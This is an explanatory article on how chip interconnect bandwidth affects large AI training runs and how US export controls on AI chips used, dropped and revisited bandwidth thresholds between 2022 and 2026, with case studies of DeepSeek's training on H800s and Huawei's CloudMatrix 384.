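# Limiting chip interconnect bandwidth to restrict large AI training clusters

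## Why large training runs need fast links between chips

Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which a computing chip can exchange data with other chips, usually given in gigabytes per second (GB/s). Developers train large AI models on thousands of chips that exchange data throughout training, so link speed helps determine how fast the whole cluster runs. A government that limits link speed could therefore, in principle, hold back the largest training runs while still allowing individual chips to be sold for smaller work. The United States wrote a bandwidth threshold into its export rules in 2022, dropped it in 2023 and returned to bandwidth in another form in 2025. Researchers have also proposed capping the number of chips that anyone can network together. Whether such limits work depends on what data chips exchange during training and how slower links affect the process.

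### One model, thousands of chips

A language model is a stack of layers, each made up of large tables of numbers (the parameters), and training adjusts those numbers until the model predicts text well. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, therefore took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. A single Nvidia H100 chip sustaining 40% of its peak speed would need about three thousand years to do that many. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) estimates that finishing in 60 days takes 18,478 H100s running at that speed, and Meta reported using more than 16,000.

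Only about a hundred of the chips are needed to hold the model in memory, and the other eighteen thousand are there to finish training on time. Training takes around 16 bytes per parameter to store the weights, the gradients (the corrections to each weight) and the optimiser's records, and by the same estimate 102 H100s have room for all of it.

In each training step, the chips run a batch of text through the model's layers (the forward pass), go back through the layers to compute the gradients (the backward pass), and then update the parameters. In ordinary synchronous training, no chip can start the next step until the update is complete, so one slow exchange of data between chips can delay the whole cluster.

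### Scale-up links and scale-out networks

A scale-up link is a very fast, short-range connection between chips in one server or rack, such as Nvidia's NVLink. A scale-out network, usually InfiniBand or a form of Ethernet, is slower and connects servers into a cluster, which is a set of chips networked closely enough to work on one training run.

Vendors quote NVLink and network speeds differently. NVLink figures count both directions, as the US export rules do, while network figures count only one and are given in gigabits (eight gigabits make a gigabyte). The table converts both to the same measure, per chip.

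| Nvidia generation | Scale-up, both directions | Scale-up, one way | Scale-out, one way | Chips per scale-up group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100) | 900 GB/s | 450 GB/s | 50 GB/s | 8 |
| Blackwell | 1,800 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 100 GB/s | 8 or 72 |
| Rubin | 3,600 GB/s | 1,800 GB/s | 200 GB/s | 8 or 72 |

The scale-up figures come from NVIDIA. The network figures come from *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026) for the H100, *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues, 2026) for a Microsoft cluster of Blackwell chips, and the technology reseller WWT for Rubin. By these figures, the scale-up link has stayed nine times as fast as the network through all three generations. It also has lower latency, which Bonato and colleagues put at a few hundred nanoseconds, against microseconds for the network.

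Links between chips are somewhat slower in practice than their rated speeds. According to *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling*, H100s summing data over NVLink reach at most around 370 GB/s of the advertised 450 GB/s, and only about 150 GB/s on a more typical message of 58 megabytes.

### What the chips send

The simplest way to use more chips is data parallelism. Each chip, or group of chips, keeps its own copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The copies compute different gradients, which they must add up so that every copy makes the same update. They do this with an all-reduce, an operation that sums data across chips and returns the total to each of them. The volume of data is large, in proportion to the number of parameters, but the exchange happens only once per step, and a chip can send the gradients for one layer while it computes the next. A scale-out network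 can usually carry this traffic. A common variant, sharded data parallelism, saves memory by storing only a slice of the model on each chip, but the chip must then fetch the missing parameters as each layer comes up.

Tensor parallelism splits individual layers across chips. Each chip multiplies its slice of a layer's table by the same inputs and gets a partial answer, and the chips must sum these partial answers, an operation called an all-reduce, before the next multiplication that depends on the result can start. *RPEG* (2026), a paper on the cost of training reasoning models, counts two all-reduces per layer in every forward pass, one after each half of the layer. *Echo* (2026) points out that a model with 80 layers therefore needs 160 per pass. The same paper attributes 50 to 60% of all communication time in large-scale training to tensor parallelism. Developers try hard to keep this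 traffic on scale-up links.

Pipeline parallelism splits the model between layers. One group of chips, called a stage, holds the first few layers, and the next group holds the next few. Each stage passes its activations (the intermediate results) to the next, and the gradients return the other way. Each boundary needs one transfer between two groups, which is light enough for the scale-out network. However, the last stage sits idle until the first results reach it. Developers shorten the wait by feeding the batch through in smaller pieces. With P stages and m pieces, the idle fraction under a simple schedule is (P − 1)/(P − 1 + m), so 16 stages are idle 48% of the time with 16 pieces and 19% with 64. Better schedules reduce this further, some of them by sending more data.

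Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer contains many alternative sub-networks ("experts") and each token passes through a few of them. It places the experts on different chips. Every such layer sends tokens to their experts and then brings the results back, and in both exchanges any chip may need to reach any other. Xu and colleagues calculate the bandwidth this requires for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that uses eight of 256 experts per token. If a chip sends out 512 tokens and all the chosen experts are on other chips, about 117 megabytes must cross its links, which takes 117 GB/s each way to finish within a millisecond. Scale-up links suit this traffic best, but the experts are often spread over more chips than those links connect. DeepSeek spread its experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so part of the traffic had to cross the slower network between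 servers.

Large runs combine these methods. Meta split each layer of Llama 3.1 405B across eight chips and divided the layers into 16 stages, so each copy of the model used 128 chips. At the scale Xu and colleagues estimate, a run would use data parallelism across 145 such copies.

### What an all-reduce costs

The standard method arranges N chips in a ring. Each chip divides its data into N pieces and passes one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers and passes the sum on. After N − 1 rounds every chip holds one finished piece, and another N − 1 rounds carry the finished pieces to everyone. Each round moves one Nth of the data, so:

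time = 2(N − 1)/N × data volume ÷ one-way bandwidth

The fraction is 1.75 for eight chips and close to 2 for a thousand, so the volume each chip must send hardly grows with the size of the group. The number of rounds does grow, and each round adds a little latency. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) show in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* that no scheme can use less traffic unless the switches do some of the adding.

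For example, eight chips might split one layer by tensor parallelism. If the layer is 8,192 numbers wide, the chips are processing 8,192 tokens, and each value takes 2 bytes, they have 134 megabytes of data to sum. A standard layer of that width has about 805 million parameters. At two operations per parameter per token, the forward pass through the layer takes 13.2 trillion operations, or 1.65 trillion per chip. A chip that does 400 trillion useful operations a second, about the rate the Llama estimate assumed for an H100, needs 4.1 milliseconds (ms) for its share.

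On 900 GB/s links, which carry 450 GB/s each way, one all-reduce takes 1.75 × 134 MB ÷ 450 GB/s, or 0.52 ms, so the layer's two all-reduces take 1.0 ms. On 400 GB/s links, the speed of the A800 and H800 chips that Nvidia made for China, they take about 2.35 ms. If the chips never compute and communicate at the same time, the layer takes 5.2 ms on the fast links and 6.5 ms on the slow ones, about 25% longer.

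That 25% penalty is close to a worst case for this layer at rated speeds. The backward pass has twice the arithmetic but the same two all-reduces, so the penalty over both passes falls to 18%. Overlapping communication with computing lowers it further. Chips have separate circuits for moving data, and if the software could always run them alongside the arithmetic circuits, even 2.35 ms of communication would add no time to 4.1 ms of computing. Tensor parallelism makes this hard because the next multiplication needs the sum from the all-reduce, so real systems fall between no overlap and full overlap.

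The penalty also depends on the model's shape. Doubling the width of the layer quadruples the arithmetic but only doubles the data the chips exchange, which cuts the forward-pass penalty from 25% to 14%. The example shows why developers keep tensor parallelism off the scale-out network where they can. If the same eight chips were in eight separate servers, with 50 GB/s each, the two all-reduces would take 9.4 ms, more than twice as long as the computing.

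A larger batch reduces the relative cost of communication in data parallelism, as a wider model does in tensor parallelism. In the Llama layout each chip holds about 3.2 billion parameters, and summing their gradients at 2 bytes each over a 50 GB/s network takes a quarter of a second. With a batch of 4 million tokens, the arithmetic for a step takes about 1.3 seconds, so the exchange would add 19% to that time if the two did not overlap. Doubling the batch doubles the arithmetic but leaves the exchange time unchanged, so the percentage added is halved.

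### Measurements at scale

Slower links make training less efficient, by an amount that varies widely between training runs. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) reports on five models that a company trained in production on between 384 and 1,664 chips. The maximum share of each training iteration spent on communication ranged from 20% to 55% across the models.

Direct tests of network speed show a similar spread. *TRANSIT* (2026) reports the effect of cutting each network adapter from 400 to 100 gigabits per second. Throughput fell by a third in a run on 24 chips with sharded data parallelism, and by 58% in a run on 16 chips that also used tensor parallelism.

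Bonato and colleagues used traces of real jobs to model how each would run on faster or slower scale-out networks. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 128 chips, increasing bandwidth from 100 to 200 gigabits per second roughly halved the time per iteration, but going beyond 800 gained little. Bandwidth barely affected the running time of Grok-1, a mixture-of-experts model from xAI, on 4,096 chips, because most of that time was spent computing. These estimates are lower bounds on running time and assume a fixed chip speed. Faster chips would finish their arithmetic sooner, so less of the communication would overlap with computing, and a network fast enough for one generation of chips may be too slow for the next.

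Extra bandwidth brings little benefit beyond some point. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) simulated a large DeepSeek model on 256 chips and found that a baseline network let the chips hide 53% of their communication behind computing. A network with six times the scale-up speed, twice the scale-out speed and larger scale-up groups raised that to 79%. Doubling both speeds from there, with groups four times larger, added two percentage points. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) calculates that each GB/s of bandwidth is enough to hide the expert traffic for 6.1 trillion operations per second of computing, and advises hardware makers to aim for that balance rather than for ever-faster links.

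Communication overhead grows with the size of the cluster. In *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*, Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with sharded data parallelism on progressively more H100s. Between 128 and 2,048 chips, throughput per chip fell by 37%, because the communication grew while each chip's share of the arithmetic stayed the same. Sixteen times the chips still gave about ten times the output, and this was a hard test because the model was small and used no other form of parallelism. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports about 80% efficiency for a 70-billion-parameter model trained on up to 4,096 chips of the Swiss supercomputer Alps, after much tuning of the communication. *RATrain* (2026) reports that on a Chinese machine with scarce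 bandwidth, four times as many processing units gave 3.88 times the throughput when the batch grew along with them.

### Where scaling stops

None of these results shows a size at which a cluster stops working, and theory suggests that limited bandwidth alone would not create one. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modelled how large a three-month training run could get, for the research group Epoch AI. When bandwidth is the bottleneck, adding chips lowers the utilisation of each one (the share of its peak speed that does useful work), typically in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. Total output still rises, and doubling the number of chips would increase it by 59 to 68%.

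Latency sets a limit on training runs that neither more chips nor more bandwidth can raise. A model's layers must run in order. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified model of training, each layer requires two multiplications on the way forward and two on the way back, each with a minimum delay of about 9 microseconds. A training step for a 100-layer model therefore takes at least 3.6 ms. Larger batches reduce the number of steps, but beyond the critical batch size they add little to what the model learns per step. With batches of 4 million tokens and steps of that minimum length, a three-month run is limited to about 2 × 10^31 operations.

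Limited bandwidth reduces efficiency long before then. In the model, H100 clusters scale almost linearly up to about 2 × 10^28 operations, roughly a hundred times the largest run of late 2024. Beyond that, utilisation drops below 80% of what one chip achieves alone. With NVLink speeds across the whole cluster, that threshold would rise to 4 × 10^29. These figures are uncertain because the estimate depends on the square of the batch size, and a more generous assumption about how batches can grow raises the first figure to 3 × 10^33.

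Anyone with slower links can therefore recover much of the lost output by adding chips, which means spending more on hardware and electricity. Idle time saves little power. In the tests by Fernandez and colleagues, the H100s that had lost 37% of their throughput still drew 620 watts each, down from 658.

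## The US export threshold on interconnect bandwidth, 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the United States made link speed part of its legal definition of a restricted AI chip. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) added entry 3A090 to the US export control list. Exporters needed a licence to send any chip covered by that entry to China, and BIS reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial.

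### The test of October 2022

A chip fell under 3A090 only if it met both of these conditions:

- Its inputs and outputs could carry 600 GB/s or more in total, counting both directions and leaving out links to volatile memory.
- Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, came to 4,800 or more.

Volatile memory is the working memory that a chip reads and writes as it computes. If the rule had counted data transfers to and from this memory, almost any AI chip would have met the bandwidth condition, since even the slowest version of Nvidia's A100 exchanges data with its own memory at more than 1,500 GB/s.

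Multiplying operations per second by bit length makes scores for different kinds of arithmetic comparable. Chips can usually do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so a raw count would give the less precise arithmetic a higher score. In BIS's example, 600 trillion 8-bit operations and 300 trillion 16-bit operations both score 4,800. If a chip had several scores, the highest one counted, and BIS took the manufacturer's advertised figures as correct.

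Both thresholds were close to the specifications of the A100, Nvidia's leading AI chip before the H100. The A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 4,992, and its NVLink connections carry exactly 600 GB/s. The H100 was well over both limits, with a score of 15,832 and NVLink bandwidth of 900 GB/s.

Under 3A090, a chip needed a licence for export to China only if it met both conditions. A manufacturer could therefore avoid the requirement by keeping the links slower than 600 GB/s, with any amount of computing power, or by keeping the score below 4,800, with links of any speed. Nvidia chose to slow the links.

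### The A800 and the H800

Within weeks Nvidia was selling Chinese customers the A800, which had the A100's computing power and 400 GB/s of NVLink. The rule covered chips that were "programmable to have" the higher speed as well as chips that already had it, so Nvidia could not have complied by using a setting that customers could undo. Nvidia said that nobody could program the A800 to exceed the limit. The chip's ordinary connection to the rest of the server also counted towards the total, but added only 64 GB/s.

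The H800, a version of the H100 for China, followed in March 2023. Reuters reported at the time that its links ran at about half the H100's speed. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, which trained its V3 model on H800s, wrote in a 2025 paper on its hardware that the links ran at 400 GB/s, down from 900 GB/s, or 44% of the original speed. The connection to the server added 128 GB/s, for a total of 528 GB/s.

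As a result, the H800 did not need a licence, even though it had more than three times the computing power of the A100, which did.

The bandwidth condition also applied to one chip at a time. It put no limit on the number of chips a customer could buy, and it left the scale-out network alone. A network adapter of that generation carries 50 GB/s each way, or 100 GB/s by BIS's way of counting, which is far below 600. DeepSeek's servers had one such adapter for every H800, as H100 servers commonly do. Tensor parallelism inside a server slowed down, while the exchange of gradients between servers could run at the usual speed. (The same rule had a separate control on supercomputers.)

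The slowdown for buyers was modest. In the earlier worked example, 400 GB/s links added 18% to a layer's training time when communication and computation did not overlap, and a buyer could make up for this with roughly a fifth more chips.

### Why BIS dropped the bandwidth test

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rewritten 3A090 on 17 October 2023, and it took effect a month later. The new version removed the "interconnect bandwidth" threshold. BIS attributed the removal to public comments, recent technology and an analysis of how the first rule had worked, in its press release *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*.

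Public comments seem to have been the least important reason for dropping the bandwidth condition. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) summarised them in the new rule, and none of those listed under 3A090 asked BIS to do this. Most were about how to do the calculations. Commenters complained that the industry had no agreed meaning for an "operation", and one asked for a clearer explanation of how to add up a chip's transfer rate. BIS replied to that request that it was keeping the bandwidth parameter in 3A090, but this was wrong, because the amended entry has no such parameter. The parameter remains only in 3A991.p, which covers much less capable chips and requires licences for a few destinations such as Iran and North Korea.

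The agency's analysis carried more weight. BIS had learned that some chips outside the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the chips inside them. It did not name the chips or publish any measurements. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, named Nvidia, which it said had designed its China chips around the parameter that BIS removed. A worst-case penalty of 18% is consistent with "nearly comparable", at least for models as wide as the one in the example.

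### Total processing performance and performance density

The new test rests on two numbers. Total processing performance (TPP) is a tidier version of the old score:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. It counts as two operations in the formula because manufacturers count it that way on their data sheets. The A100 performs 156 trillion of them per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16, or 4,992, the same as before.

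Performance density is TPP divided by the applicable area of the chip in square millimetres. Only logic circuits with non-planar transistors count towards the area, which in practice means manufacturing processes of about 16 nanometres or finer. Separate memory stacks do not count, even when they share a package with the processor.

BIS set these thresholds for chips designed or marketed for data centres:

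| Requirement for China | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Licence (3A090.a) | 4,800 or more | any |
| Licence (3A090.a) | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Advance notice (3A090.b) | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| Advance notice (3A090.b) | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

A seller who gives advance notice waits up to 25 days for the government to decide whether the sale needs a full licence. Chips for other markets, such as gaming, are exempt below a TPP of 4,800 and need only advance notice above it.

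The A800 and H800 both have a TPP above 4,800, so deleting the bandwidth condition was enough to make them require a licence. Performance density addressed a different workaround, buying many small chips instead of a few large ones. Suppose a manufacturer cut the H100's design down to a quarter of its size. Each small chip would have a TPP of 3,958, below the 4,800 threshold, and four of them would match an H100. But each would have the same performance density as the H100, about 19, so it would need a licence too. As CSET explains, BIS already added together the performance of chips on the same circuit board, so the gap left to close was small chips on separate boards.

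Lowering the TPP threshold to 1,600 for every chip would also have closed it, but CSET thinks officials wanted to avoid restricting discontinued data centre chips and ordinary gaming cards. Nvidia's V100, from 2017, shows how the density test exempts older chips. It has a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 815 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.5, so it needs neither a licence nor notice under 3A090.

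### The H20

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, reversed the earlier compromise by keeping the H100's 900 GB/s links and giving up most of its computing power. By its published specifications, the H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That gives it a TPP of 2,368, which is 32 points below the level that would have required advance notice. On a die the size of the H100's, 814 square millimetres, its density is 2.9, also under the relevant limit of 3.2.

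| Chip | TPP | Performance density | NVLink (GB/s) | 2022 test | 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | No licence | Licence |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | No licence | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | No licence | No licence |

The H20 would have passed the 2022 test as well, since fast links alone did not put a chip under 3A090.

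For training, the H20 was a much worse chip than the H800. At 40% of peak speed, as in the earlier example, eight H20s take about 29 ms for the layer's forward pass, with 28 ms for arithmetic and 1 ms for the two all-reduces. Eight H800s take 6.5 ms. The H20 computes too slowly to make full use of its fast links here.

The H20 was better suited to running trained models. A chip generating text has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, so memory speed often limits how fast it runs. The H20's DRAM bandwidth, the rate at which it reads and writes its own memory, is 4,000 GB/s, compared with 3,350 GB/s for the H100.

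### The licence notices of April 2025

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to export the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Nvidia disclosed this in a securities filing and said the government was concerned about such chips being used in Chinese supercomputers. AMD received a similar notice for its MI308 chip.

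Such notices bind the companies that receive them, and BIS did not publish these as a regulation, so the exact limits come from press reports. A chip reportedly needed a licence if it reached 1,400 GB/s of DRAM bandwidth, 1,100 GB/s of input/output bandwidth, or 1,700 GB/s for the two combined.

On these figures, the H20 exceeded the threshold because of its DRAM bandwidth, which was nearly three times the limit. Its NVLink and server connections add up to 1,028 GB/s, slightly under the limit of 1,100 GB/s. US controls again covered bandwidth, but the limit on links was looser than in 2022, and the limit on memory bandwidth was new.

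However, the combined limit was strict for chips with fast memory. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a new Nvidia chip for China, the RTX6000D, had 1,398 GB/s of memory bandwidth, just under the 1,400 GB/s memory limit. The combined limit leaves such a chip only about 300 GB/s for all its links, half of what the 2022 rule allowed. That is enough for an ordinary server connection but not for the A800's NVLink. The notices also had no minimum for computing power, so manufacturers could no longer avoid the restrictions by reducing computing power instead.

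The H20 did not stay shut out for long, since the government began to grant licences for it that summer.

### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed licensing for much more powerful chips. Exports from the United States to China still need a licence, but BIS now reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. It still presumes denial for chips above either limit.

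BIS gives the Nvidia H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. The H200 has the same computing power as the H100 but faster memory, at 4,800 GB/s. With that computing power and 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth, it would have met both conditions of the 2022 test by a wide margin. The MI325X comes close to both limits, with a TPP of about 20,900 and memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s.

The new policy sets no limit on interconnect bandwidth. Applicants must declare it, along with the chip's other specifications, and explain any change since the product's launch. An independent US-headquartered laboratory with no stake in the sale then tests a sample of each shipment to confirm that the chips are no faster than declared. BIS defines interconnect bandwidth broadly, as the two-way transfer rate over all of a chip's inputs and outputs, except links to other chips in the same package. Manufacturers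 must include any DRAM traffic they leave out of this figure in the DRAM figure, so they cannot hide bandwidth by relabelling it. Officials could therefore take the declared bandwidth into account when they decide on an application, but the rule does not define what speed would be too high.

Another condition makes it harder to sell a chip designed for the Chinese market, as the A800 was. The total TPP of a product exported to China may not exceed half the total that the seller has shipped to American customers. A chip sold only in China cannot meet this condition, even if it falls under the thresholds.

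These are still the main published chip-level tests as of December 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) summarises the rule that took effect on 19 November. It lists a new control on data centres, licence requirements for more countries and the repeal of most of an unenforced 2025 rule, but no change to the 3A090 thresholds or to the January policy. Apart from private notices like those of April 2025, a chip's link speed does not currently determine whether it needs a licence for China or how BIS reviews the application.

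### Was the 2022 design a mistake?

There is a reasonable case for BIS's original bandwidth condition, because it spares people who use chips singly. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card, for example, has a TPP of around 5,300, but it has no NVLink and exchanges only 64 GB/s with the rest of the computer. Exporters could ship it to China freely under the 2022 test. Since November 2023 they have had to give advance notice, although the card's slow links make it a poor choice for a large cluster.

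BIS removed the bandwidth test, but in the same document it asked the public for technical ways to exempt chips that could not work together in large numbers.

A fixed limit on links would also have slowed chips more as they improved. Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200 does about 2.3 times as much arithmetic per second as the H100. On a B200 with 400 GB/s links, the forward pass in the layer example would have taken 79% longer than on a normal B200, again with no overlap. On the H800, the same limit adds 25%. BIS dropped the test before it could learn how much this mattered in practice.

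But a slowed B200 would still have finished the layer in 4.2 ms, compared with 5.2 ms for an unrestricted H100. As long as the rule didn't limit the computing power of chips with interconnect bandwidth below 600 GB/s, Chinese customers could have kept buying better chips every generation, though with a growing handicap.

The threshold was also very high for its purpose. In 2023, BIS described a chip it might exempt, which could be connected in groups of up to 256 with no more than 1 GB/s of bandwidth to the outside in at least one direction. This would limit the connection between groups, which the 2022 test did not, and 1 GB/s is a tiny fraction of what an H800 could send through its network adapter.

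On balance, the 2022 threshold was a poor way to slow down large training runs, because it restricted only the links inside the server and still left them fairly fast. The limit on computing power that replaced it did far more, as the H20's 29 ms shows, but it slows a customer with eight chips as much as one with eight thousand.

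## How developers compensate for slow links or weak chips

Chinese developers have had to work with good chips with slow links, such as the H800, and with weaker chips made in China. DeepSeek got around the H800's slow links with software that sent less data and sent most of it while the chips were computing. Huawei could not match Nvidia's chips, so it connected hundreds of its own with very fast links. Other researchers have developed low-communication training, in which groups of chips train separately for many steps between exchanges of updates.

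### How DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower chip-to-chip links that Nvidia could sell to China until late 2023. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the run took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so training it took about a tenth as much arithmetic as training Llama 3.1 405B on a similar amount of text.

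DeepSeek trained its model without tensor parallelism, which puts the most traffic on the links inside a server. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that limited NVLink bandwidth made tensor parallelism inefficient for training, though DeepSeek still used it at times to run the finished model. Tensor parallelism also saves memory, so DeepSeek had to save memory in other ways, such as recomputing some intermediate results instead of storing them. It also divided the model into 16 pipeline stages.

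DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over eight servers, which put heavy traffic on the scale-out network because the eight experts chosen for a token could all be on different servers. To reduce this traffic, DeepSeek grouped the experts by server and limited each token to experts on at most four servers. A token then crosses the network once per server, and NVLink copies it to the right chips inside, which cuts the worst case from eight crossings to four. DeepSeek also sent tokens to the experts as 8-bit numbers, which halved the data compared with 16-bit numbers, but kept the returning results at 16 bits to protect accuracy.

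Even so, moving tokens between servers took about as long as the computing. DeepSeek overlapped most of this communication with computation, using a pipeline schedule called DualPipe. It pairs the forward pass of one piece of the batch with the backward pass of another, so that a chip can compute on one piece while the other's data is in transit. It also feeds pieces in from both ends of the pipeline, which shortens the wait at the start. This takes more memory, because each chip has to keep two copies of its share of the parameters. Zhao and colleagues still report about 2 seconds of idle time in each 20-second step.

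Communication also used up part of each chip's processing capacity. On the H800, the processing units that do the arithmetic also have to forward data between InfiniBand and NVLink. DeepSeek set aside 20 of the chip's 132 units, about 15%, for this work. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes this as inefficient and recommends that chip makers build separate hardware for it.

### What V3 shows about the bandwidth limit

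There is good evidence that the bandwidth limit was too weak to matter much for the training of DeepSeek's V3, which came close to the leading closed models of the time in DeepSeek's own tests. NVLink on the H800 still delivered about 160 GB/s each way in practice, 3.2 times the speed of the network adapters. DeepSeek calculated that each token could have used up to 13 experts instead of eight with the same communication overhead, because NVLink had capacity to spare. Faster NVLink would therefore have done little for the expert traffic, since the slower part was the network, which the 2022 rule did not restrict.

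Zhao and colleagues present the eight InfiniBand adapters in each server as compensation for the slower NVLink, although H100 servers usually have the same number. They also report that the chips achieved 43.7% of their 16-bit peak speed, similar to the 40% assumed for H100s in the Llama estimate. This similarity is weak evidence about how much the slow links reduced performance, because DeepSeek did most of its multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which the H800 handles twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Measured against the 8-bit peak, the figure would be about 22%.

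The evidence that the limit hindered DeepSeek comes partly from DeepSeek itself. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* calls communication bandwidth "a critical bottleneck" in training mixture-of-experts models, and Zhao and colleagues describe the cut in NVLink speed as a challenge. DeepSeek's engineers wrote their own communication code, partly in low-level chip instructions, and the $5.6 million does not include that work. They also had to restrict which experts a token could use. If the 20 reserved units had been free for arithmetic, each chip would have had up to 18% more computing power. An unrestricted H100 would not have recovered all of that, because it would also have had to forward data arriving from the network.

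The only full-scale comparison that Zhao and colleagues report is between two network layouts, both on H800s, which processed 272.8 and 272.5 billion tokens a day. There is no run of the same model on H100s with software tuned for their faster links, so the slowdown from the H800's slower NVLink cannot be separated from the communication overhead that any large mixture-of-experts model has.

The limit probably slowed V3 only slightly, and much of the burden was engineering work that DeepSeek could reuse. A rule that also covered the network would have restricted the part of the system DeepSeek was struggling with, so this case does not show that every bandwidth limit would fail. The number of chips may have mattered more than either kind of link. The network design could have connected 16,384 chips, but Zhao and colleagues write that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to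 just over two thousand.

### DeepSeek's later models

DeepSeek also built R1, its early 2025 reasoning model, on Nvidia hardware. V4, released in April 2026, is poor evidence about training on restricted hardware because accounts of how it was trained conflict. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's Ascend chips to train the model. The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, which draws on Reuters, reported more narrowly that Huawei said its chips were used for part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller of the two V4 models. DeepSeek did not say whether it had also used Nvidia chips, and according to Quartz (2026) the split is unknown. Reuters also reported an unnamed US official's claim that DeepSeek had trained V4 on Nvidia's most advanced chips despite the export controls, but could not learn how the official knew.

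*DeepSeek-V4* describes a method that divides the experts into small waves, so that a chip can start computing on one wave while the tokens for the next are still arriving. DeepSeek tested it on both Nvidia and Ascend chips and found that it ran models 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as good code without this overlap. Communication within an expert layer now took less time than computing, whereas in V3 the two had taken about the same time. DeepSeek concluded that such a system could tolerate slower links without losing speed.

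### Huawei's CloudMatrix 384

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910C chips in one scale-up group, compared with 72 chips in Nvidia's largest current groups. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a single network, Unified Bus, that lets any chip send data directly to any other. Data usually moves more slowly between servers or racks, but here it slows only when it leaves the group of 384.

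Nvidia's 72 chips fit in one rack, but Huawei's fill twelve racks of 32 chips each, plus four racks of switches. Links between racks cover longer distances, and Huawei uses optical fibre throughout, where traditional systems use copper. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* counts 6,912 optical transceivers (devices that convert electrical signals to light and back), or 18 per chip.

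The table compares the system with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack. The computing figures come from TechRadar's *No Nvidia?* and are for 16-bit operations, in petaflops (thousands of trillions per second). The memory and electricity ratios come from BestHub's *How Huawei’s CloudMatrix 384 Challenges Nvidia’s AI Supercomputers*. BestHub is a less established source, but Tom's Hardware also puts the power use at about four times Nvidia's.

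| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Computing power (petaflops) | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
| Memory capacity | | | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth | | | 2.1 |
| Electricity use | | | 4.1 |

Each Ascend chip has about 31% of the computing power of the Nvidia chip, so Huawei needs more than three times as many for the same total. Huawei also needs more electricity for the same amount of computing: 2.3 times as much according to Tom's Hardware, and 2.6 times according to Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*. Patel and colleagues also point out that China has abundant electricity, which makes the extra power use less of a problem there than in many other places.

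The system's best published results are for running models. Zuo and colleagues, who work at Huawei and the Chinese AI company SiliconFlow, ran DeepSeek-R1 with its experts spread over 160 Ascend 910C chips, each of which has two processor dies, with one expert on each die. The system generated 1,943 tokens per second per chip, with less than 50 milliseconds between tokens for each user. Per unit of computing power, this beat the published results for Nvidia's H100s and H800s. That measure favors systems with weak chips and strong links, and the result does not show that an Ascend chip is faster or cheaper to use than an Nvidia one.

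### Training on Ascend chips

Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, reports that Chinese chipmakers have done well at running models but are struggling with training. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), one of the most detailed accounts of training on Chinese chips, describes how engineers at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute used CloudMatrix 384 hardware to post-train DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. Post-training adapts a finished model to particular tasks and usually takes much less computation than training from scratch. For DeepSeek-V3, it took 5,000 of the 2.788 million chip-hours used in training.

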